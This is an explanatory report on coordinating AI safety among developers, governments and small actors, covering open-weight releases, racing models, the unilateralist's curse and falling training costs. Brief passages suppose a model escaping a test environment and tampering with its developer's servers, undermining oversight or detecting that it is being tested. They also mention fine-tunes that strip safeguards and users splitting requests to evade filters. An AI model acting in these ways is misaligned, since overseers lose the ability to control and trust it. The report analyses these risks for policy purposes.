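# Coordinating AI safety across developers and governments, and the problem of small and non-state actors

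## What must be kept safe, and who can build or run it

To coordinate on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, companies, governments and researchers try to agree on how to build, test, release and monitor powerful AI systems. Their methods include voluntary promises between companies, national laws, agreements between states, and controls on the specialised chips that AI needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that coalitions usually handle AI's risks better than single companies or countries, because the risks are global.

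Safety efforts have so far concentrated on frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the management of many AI risks has been led by these companies' voluntary self-governance and by regulation aimed at them. But powerful AI also reaches small firms, criminal groups and people working alone at home, and a rule that binds a large company may not apply to them.

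### How a model comes to exist

This section concerns general-purpose models, which can write text, produce computer code and carry out tasks on a computer. Each contains a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined in layers. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Developers train the network by showing it an example, measuring how wrong its output is, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this billions or trillions of times. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and a suitable machine can run the model.

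The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. Developers collect and clean data, then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which gives it broad knowledge. Next, they fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that it answers questions helpfully or refuses dangerous requests, for example. Fine-tuning needs much less computing power than pre-training, and people who had no part in building the model can do it. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product with a chat window, access to tools, and filters that block harmful requests. ChatGPT is the product built around the GPT-5 model.

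Compute is the computing power used to train a model or to run a finished one, which is called inference. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. Training compute has become a weaker guide to a model's ability because developers now get much of their improvement from fine-tuning and from letting a model work longer on each question during inference.

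### What changes when anyone can download the weights

A developer can keep a model private, offer it through an app, let other companies' software send it requests through an application programming interface (API), or publish the weights for download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) identifies publishing the weights as the critical boundary. Before that, the developer can update the filters, cut off a customer, monitor how people use the model or shut it down, but it can do none of these things to copies that other people have downloaded.

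An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. Such models are often called "open source", but the term often overstates what developers release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it. For safety, the weights are the part that matters. Licence terms do little to control how people use them. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

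Two OpenAI releases show the difference. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI hosted itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI can't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help) are also less effective once a model is downloaded, because a user can switch off an external filter and weaken trained refusals with further fine-tuning.

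### Alignment, containment and non-proliferation

People who talk about keeping AI safe may have any of three aims in mind, and success at one does not bring the others.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, but developers and users may want different things. A model that helps a user write malware is serving that user's intentions, and only the developer's safeguards can prevent this. Better alignment techniques can make a model more obedient without resolving whose intentions it should follow.

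Containment means keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set, such as a closed test environment. Axios noted in *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) that the word once referred to the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion and now mostly comes up in connection with nuclear power. Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was then urging governments to license powerful AI systems. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), which he wrote as head of Microsoft's AI division, he defined containment as "secure and control" and distinguished it from alignment, which he described as making a system care enough about people not to harm them. He argued that every laboratory, startup and government would have to work at both permanently, and that "bad actors" and "garage tinkerers" would be a further problem.

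Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. It can fail even when containment holds. If a thief copies a model's weights, the capability has spread even if the model never exceeded its limits. Containment can also fail without proliferation, as when a model breaks out of a test environment and tampers with its developer's servers but no new actor gains the capability.

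### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes using AI. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that does things its operators did not intend and cannot stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, such cases require a system with the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The report's experts judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues were describing behaviour that undermines control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning.

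Biological misuse and loss of control call for different remedies. Bengio and colleagues want screening of commercial DNA orders and studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker to address misuse. For loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Checking customers' identities helps prevent misuse but does little to prevent loss of control, since an honest customer can be running a badly aligned model.

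These risks can overlap, since someone might deliberately direct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that it ought to be free. Saeri and colleagues had to deal with this overlap when they asked 272 experts, in late 2025, to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They put a harm under "weapons and cyberattacks" if it required a person to use the AI, and under "dangerous capabilities" if it could arise through misuse, misalignment or accident. The experts' average estimate was a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody added new precautions. The definition of catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. The financial threshold is much lower, so the estimate should not be read as a forecast of mass death.

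### The actors

Frontier developers work on a scale that few others can approach. The research group Epoch AI estimates from their power capacity that OpenAI's data centres are equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and says that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on such companies for access to compute. Open-weight developers have far smaller budgets, according to Interconnects' analysis *What comes next with open models*.

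At the other end of the scale, a label such as "terrorist" or "hacker" is a poor guide to what a person can do. Zhang proposes describing a possible attacker by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Skill ranges from typing requests into someone else's chatbot to altering a model's weights, and money from under $1,000 to over $10 million. The attributes vary independently, so a small extremist cell might have almost no money or equipment but have real expertise and months to prepare.

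Developers' own safety policies are often vaguer than this. Of the twelve that Zhang surveyed, some refer to "low-skilled" actors without defining the term, and others describe no attacker at all. The policy of the AI company Magic is more specific, describing a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute.

| Actor | Typical resources | Motives | Who has leverage over them |
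|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Very large chip fleets, mostly rented in some cases; scarce specialist staff | Revenue, a technical lead, a stated public mission | Governments; cloud companies and chip makers; investors, customers and staff |
| Startups | A few people to a few hundred; rented compute; often another company's model underneath | A working product, growth, the next funding round | The supplier of the model; cloud companies; investors; national law, unless they fall below its thresholds |
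| Open-weight developers | Enough compute to train near the frontier, on smaller budgets | Adoption, reputation, research, commercial or national advantage | Before release, home governments, chip suppliers and business partners; afterwards, almost nobody can reach the copies |
| States | Military and intelligence budgets; legal power over domestic firms | Security, economic strength, military advantage | Other states, through treaties, export controls and deterrence; in some countries, courts and voters |
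| Criminal and terrorist groups | Anything from one person with a few thousand dollars to a syndicate with specialists | Money; political or religious violence | Police and intelligence services; providers of hosted AI; sellers of compute and of dangerous materials |
| Independent tinkerers | Consumer hardware or a small rented cluster; spare time | Curiosity, research, useful tools, occasionally a cause | Sites that host models and code; cloud companies; their peers; ordinary law, once someone identifies them |

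The rows overlap. A company can be both a frontier developer and a publisher of open weights, and a startup can be two people in a flat. The actors most exposed to the risks also differ from those with most of the leverage. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted considered AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for addressing the risks, and users and the general public most vulnerable to them.

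Non-state actors are people or groups who act without a government's authority, including criminals, terrorists and individuals. A garage-scale actor is an individual or tiny team, whatever their motive, working with consumer hardware or a small rented cluster. Most independent developers do useful work. They adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking, and outside researchers have used the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 for safety studies that a closed model would not have allowed. Hugging Face (2026), the main site for publishing open models, reports that independent or unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, slightly ahead of industry's share.

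Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. That looks like a small minority next to the more than 200,000 text-generation models that Özcan and colleagues counted on Hugging Face in July 2025, though the comparison is rough and leaves out whatever people do in private.

Carelessness may be a more common problem than malice. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, apparently harmless fine-tuning, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. A hobbyist can also give an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) a payment card and a cloud account, then leave it running unsupervised. The hobbyist intends no harm, but the agent now has the kind of access and permissions that make a loss of control worse.

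### Three routes to a powerful model

Some defences, such as screening DNA orders or patching software, work no matter which AI model an attacker uses. Whether controls on the model itself work depends on how the attacker got it.

A person needs little more than an account to use a hosted model. The weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, look for patterns of abuse, ban accounts, and repair or withdraw the model for everyone at once. Governments can regulate this kind of access by placing duties on the provider. Users sometimes get around the provider's controls by rephrasing a forbidden request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. Some providers also let customers fine-tune hosted models, and researchers have used this access to undo safeguards.

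Running or modifying an open-weight model takes more skill, but somebody else has already paid for the training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best of these models only about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. The developer has to act before release. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist tampering, have testers retrain the model for harmful tasks to see what it could do, and give access to small groups first. After release, a hosting site can delete a harmful version, which delays casual users but not determined ones. A cloud company can refuse to rent out chips, but this matters only if the model is too big for the user's own machine. Someone who steals a model's weights is in much the same position, possibly with a stronger model, so the developer's security is also a control on this route. The *International AI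 Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

Training a model from scratch takes data, expertise and, above all, compute. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a garage-scale actor who starts from nothing can train only something much smaller or narrower. Limits on compute have their main effect on this kind of training, because chip makers, exporters and data-centre operators can notice very large orders, and a law can attach duties to large training runs. These limits weaken as developers learn to spread training across many sites and to train equally capable models with less compute.

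Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can combine these routes. A small team can send a hosted model thousands of questions and use the answers to fine-tune an open-weight model, with a fraction of the compute that the stronger model needed. The company hosting the stronger model might spot this in its logs. If the stronger model is also open-weight, the team can run it privately, and the company has no logs of that use to check.

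## Why one careful developer is not enough

A developer can train, test and guard its own models well, but it has little control over its rivals or over people who modify a downloaded model. If a disaster caused by any one of them would harm everyone, safety is what economists call a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they helped provide it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

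How much one careful contributor can protect the others depends on how their contributions combine. Economists had traditionally added them up, but Hirshleifer (1983) described two other rules in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contribution provides, while under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution protects everyone.

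### When one failure harms everyone

Disease eradication is a weakest-link good. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), points out that one country's failure to eliminate a disease foils the whole effort. Similarly, careless prescribing in one country can produce drug-resistant germs that spread to all the others. AI safety would also be a weakest-link good if a single badly aligned or stolen model could do worldwide harm.

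The risk of a disaster grows with the number of developers and the years they operate. Suppose each developer has a chance p of causing a disaster in any one year, and that failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that n developer-years all pass safely is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an illustrative p of 1%, that chance is about 39% for 50 developer-years (five companies for ten years, say) and more than 99% for 500.

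If one of the five companies becomes perfectly safe, the other four still have 40 developer-years between them, and the chance of disaster falls only from 39% to 33%. If all five companies halved their annual risk instead, the chance would fall to 22%. One careful developer does even less when another is much more careless than the rest. With four companies at 0.1% a year and a fifth at 5%, the ten-year risk is about 42%, and making the four careful companies perfectly safe would only reduce it to 40%.

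Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because developers use similar methods and sometimes build on the same model. In the extreme case, all five companies share every flaw and fail in the same years. There are then only ten separate chances of disaster in ten years, so the total risk is about 10% instead of 39%. But any failure then affects all five systems, leaving none to help with the recovery.

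Uncertainty about p also changes the result. Suppose the annual risk is the same for every developer and is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average is still 1%, but the chance of disaster over 500 developer-years falls from 99% to 50%, because either the technology is safe or a disaster is almost certain. So the calculation doesn't prove that disaster is inevitable, but it does show that a risk that looks tolerable for one company in one year can become intolerable across an industry.

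In a weakest-link problem, nobody can rely on others to make up for their own neglect, and Hirshleifer showed that this reduces the usual shortfall in public goods. Differences between contributors still cause problems. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyses computer systems whose reliability depends on the least effort that anyone makes. The person with the least to gain from reliability, relative to the burden of effort, sets the level for everybody, and extra effort by the others is wasted. When that burden varies from person to person, adding people makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care very burdensome.

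One remedy is to help whoever is struggling. Rich countries had already eliminated smallpox at home before the global campaign began, but some poor countries could not afford to. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods puts the extra cost of eradication at about $100 million, against benefits of about $1.35 billion a year, yet the campaign nearly failed. Varian's remedy is a legal standard of due care, under which anyone who falls short must pay for the others' losses if the system fails. This could work on a company with assets and a known address, but it would do little about an anonymous person running a modified model at home.

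### When developers race

The calculation above treats p as fixed, but competition can raise it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

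A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

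- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team on average, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is εse/μ.
- The cut makes a disaster more likely only if this team wins, which it would have done anyway with probability 1/n. The expected cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium, the gain from cutting corners equals the expected harm, which gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win and so expects less harm from its own corner-cutting, while the gain stays the same. Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

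Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge tends to increase the danger. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Extra teams generally increase the danger, but they can reduce it if teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. In this case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

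The finding about knowledge depends on each team making a single choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's capability is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader voluntarily waits for the threshold to catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible.

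Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Openness about capabilities is therefore useful when rivals can keep adjusting their plans, though it is dangerous when they make a single choice they can't reverse. Frontier developers revise their plans constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's version seems closer to their situation. But that version assumes that both firms face the same known risk, and a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated would have less reason to wait.

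*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what one developer's restraint achieves, using a model in which three companies decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Gan takes the starting point from a published scenario in which racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the companies' joint interest would lengthen this period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

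If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals reduce the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what the common rule achieves. Because the 75% is an assumption, the useful result is the comparison between acting alone and acting together.

Gan also distinguishes two ways an extra company might add risk. In the first, it brings a new danger of its own, as in the calculation with p. Companies then sometimes slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five. In the second, the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many companies there are, so a newcomer adds risk only by intensifying the race. The chance of catastrophe is then 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

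There is less evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback at the end. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference.

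In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so. Players who were ahead also tended to take fewer risks, though this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt others too, so the game is better evidence about imitation than about shared catastrophe.

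Companies face a milder form of the same pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. It adds that much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the company, which gives the company less reason to prevent it.

### When everyone means well

Harm can occur even without rivalry or carelessness. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a step that affects the others. Each person estimates the step's value separately, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful step will still be taken if one person overestimates its value enough, so the most optimistic member in effect decides for the whole group.

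If each of 20 people has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one of them will take it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a step is harmful enough that one person would misjudge it about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one misjudges it is about 50%. They also cite the release of European rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who in 1859 thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

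Publishing the weights of a powerful model poses the same problem. If 20 developers hold similar models and 19 decide that release is too dangerous, the twentieth can still release its own. The 64% chance of a mistaken release assumes, like the developer-years calculation, that developers make errors independently. If all 20 rely on the same safety tests, they will tend to be right or wrong together. That makes a mistaken release less likely than 64%, but a flaw in the tests could lead all of them to the same mistake.

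The curse also works in reverse. When a plan needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic member can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. A safety agreement that required every developer's approval would have this weakness.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity" as a general remedy. When any member of a group could act alone, each should become less willing to do so, until the group is no more likely to act than it should be. The paper describes several ways of doing this.

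People can begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning, which sometimes settles the disagreement. But the evidence may be too dangerous to share, and the people involved may not know who the others are.

Someone who can't consult the others can still allow for their probable doubts, since the only person who wants to go ahead may have overestimated the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious to be in a simple case where the typical error in an estimate is one unit. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, at least 1.

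The group can also agree on who decides. Members may keep their own opinions but follow a law, a majority vote or an appointed decision-maker, a policy that Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following year produced guidelines. National laws can settle the decision within a country, but if countries disagree, the most permissive one may end up deciding for the rest.

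Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this history as a reason to welcome unilateral action.

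Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies often had the opposite problem of too much deference. The objection is strongest for reversible steps. A developer that wrongly withholds a model can release it later, but it cannot take back weights it wrongly published.

### When one strong contributor is enough

Some safety work follows the best-shot rule. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, mentions a missile system that could divert an asteroid. If one country builds it, everyone on Earth is protected. A new alignment technique could be a best-shot good once its inventor publishes it, as could the discovery of a flaw in widely used software.

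Best-shot goods have their own incentive problem, since everyone who could provide one can hope that somebody else will. Hirshleifer showed that they are underprovided even more than ordinary public goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this with volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and confirmed that people left the work to others most often under the best-shot rule and least often under the weakest-link rule. A contributor may still provide the good alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. A frontier developer that needs a safety technique for its own products is often in that position.

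The same problem can involve both rules. An American charity paid for the research behind two polio vaccines used around the world, so a single effort was enough to create the knowledge. Eradicating polio still requires every country to vaccinate. Similarly, one laboratory can discover how to make a model safer, but everyone who trains or modifies a powerful model has to apply the discovery.

### Can a leader pull the others up?

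In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a company can influence whether others apply such discoveries. He uses "race to the top" to describe trying to make responsible practices attractive to competitors. They can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and competition for staff gives them a reason to. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

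Amodei accepts that this strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the whole field by being ahead. He also calls for outside evaluators, government limits on the pace of development and coordination with China, rather than relying on example alone.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic is running two races, because its example draws other companies towards both better safety practices and superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so rivals who matched them would still be unsafe. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can set an example without being in first place, which weakens the safety case for trying to lead. He thinks the hiring mechanism may mislead too, because candidates might praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in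 at Anthropic.

Whether a good example is enough to spread a safety practice depends partly on how far the practice would set a company back. A company can copy a published technique or a better kind of risk report without falling far behind, so an example might be enough. A company that slows down would fall much further behind. In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. The evidence so far fits this pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence about how well these work in the long term.

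How rivals respond to a leader's speed also matters. If they would race just as hard without Anthropic, then its presence at the front adds little danger and its good example is a clear gain. If they speed up to catch it, the benefit of its example has to outweigh the lost time. Gan finds that when three companies are racing evenly, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down if the prize for commercial leadership is worth more than three times what each company would have without it, and to speed up if the prize is worth less than that. Nobody knows which case describes the industry, and Amodei's evidence about hiring doesn't help answer that question.

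Finally, the strategy works only on organisations that care about recruits, customers and the press, as frontier developers and many startups do. A criminal group with a downloaded model doesn't care about these, and a hobbyist may never hear of the practices leading companies have adopted. If people like these can obtain a model capable of catastrophic harm, the weakest-link calculation applies to them however well those companies behave.

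## How capability reaches small actors

Frontier developers usually create new AI capabilities, at great expense, and criminal groups and hobbyists get them later. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its availability to a given class of actors. The lag varies by class. For example, a company that can rent a few hundred chips will usually get a capability well before someone with one graphics card at home.

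Capability spreads as models become cheaper to train and use, and through published methods, open-weight releases, distillation and theft. These channels reinforce one another. For example, a published method makes training cheaper, which lets more companies build models and release the weights.

### Cheaper training and published methods

Training a model takes chips, data and methods for using them. As the methods improve, the same capability takes less compute. Measuring this improvement is awkward because benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to test models, don't stay useful for long. Weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, and a few years later strong ones all score near 100%.

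In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined about 40 benchmarks into one scale. Their statistical model gives each AI model a single capability score, much like a chess rating, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Because the benchmarks overlap, the method can compare models that were never tested on the same one. The researchers rated about 200 models, added estimates of training compute, and separated the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. They found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

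A single number can't describe everything a model does, and developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without improving it generally. The data ended in November 2025, so the estimate doesn't cover 2026 models.

Suppose that training a model with a given capability costs $100 million today, and that the cost falls sixfold each year, in line with the compute required. The cost would be about $2.8 million after two years ($100 million ÷ 6²) and about $13,000 after five. The result depends heavily on the rate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives a slower one, with models becoming about three times cheaper to develop each year. The tenfold column below is only an illustration.

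| Years from now | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year | Tenfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $460,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 | $410,000 | $13,000 | $1,000 |

These figures cover only the final training run. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went on experiments, according to media reports analysed by Epoch AI, and a newcomer would have to repeat some of that work unless somebody published the results. The newcomer would also need data and skilled staff, whose cost may not fall at all. But chips are also getting cheaper, so the dollar cost of training could fall faster than the amount of compute it needs.

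The five-year figure is much less reliable than the two-year one. A few years of data from large models can't show that the trend would continue down to a $13,000 training run. Some techniques may work only on large models, and some capabilities may need a model above a certain size. Part of the saving may come from training on the answers of stronger models, which must be built first.

Much of the knowledge needed to build a capable model is in published research. The Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model described three techniques. One reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text, another uses only part of the network for each piece of text, and the third trains the model to predict several pieces of text at once. Epoch AI credits these techniques with making V3 the best open model of its kind at the time, with a tenth of the compute used for the next best,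 Meta's Llama 3.

A paper shares methods but not the chips needed to use them, so other companies usually benefit first. Small actors benefit later, when those companies release cheaper models. Developers can slow this spread by keeping their methods secret, but staff who change jobs take knowledge with them, and a rival that knows something is possible has a reason to keep trying to do it.

### Cheaper use

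Someone who uses a finished model pays for inference but not for training. They either pay a provider or supply their own hardware and electricity. Lower prices help attackers, because someone who can afford 1,000 attempts at a difficult task has a better chance of success than someone who can afford ten.

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The cost of answering a question may have fallen less, because many newer models write out long chains of reasoning and so use far more tokens per answer.

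Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of completing a whole benchmark. They collected the lowest token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and calculated how the price of a given score changed over time. On tests of advanced science and competition mathematics, it fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 would cost between $1 and $4 two years later. They had much less data for software engineering, and their estimate was so uncertain that the price there may not have fallen at all.

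Prices also fell unevenly, by 31-fold a year for the highest scores on the science test and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Some of the overall fall came from competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which leave less room for profit because any company can host them, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. They estimated that algorithms improved by about threefold a year.

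The cost of running the benchmarks on new models stayed level or rose because these models were larger and reasoned for longer, so the best available performance did not get cheaper. A user with little money may therefore get much less out of the same model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on its Intelligence Index at the lowest effort setting, for about $1 a task, and 58 at the highest, for about $10 a task. But cheaper alternatives score nearly as high. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored 55 for $1.27 a task.

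Providers of hosted models can refuse customers or limit their use. People who run a model themselves must at least pay for chips and electricity.

### Open-weight releases

An open-weight release is the biggest shortcut for a small actor, who gets a finished model for the price of a download.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the leading open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on 3 December 2026. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a scale that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

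A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka found that several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at release, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days.

Estimates made with other methods are similar. Epoch AI's four-month estimate comes from an index based on the method of Ho and colleagues. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, used the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Its estimate was 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

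The real lag is probably longer, because these comparisons measure it from the date a closed model goes on sale. Raschka points out that a laboratory may have reached the same score earlier with a model it kept private.

Public benchmarks may also overstate the capability of open-weight models. Questions that are available online can end up in a model's training data, or its developer can train it on similar ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from May 2026, compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

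Artificial Analysis saw a similar change in October 2026, when it revised its Intelligence Index so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of it. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The firm changed several tests at the same time, so the private tests may not explain the whole increase. The gap also varied widely by subject. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on a set of scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for the leader, but it scored higher than any other model on a test of work in a computer terminal.

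Finally, a small actor that can download a model may not be able to run it. The weights of Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one of the recommended set-ups uses at least 64 AI chips. According to Mozilla figures reported by Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A small actor can instead pay a company to host a large open-weight model, but that company may keep records or refuse the work.

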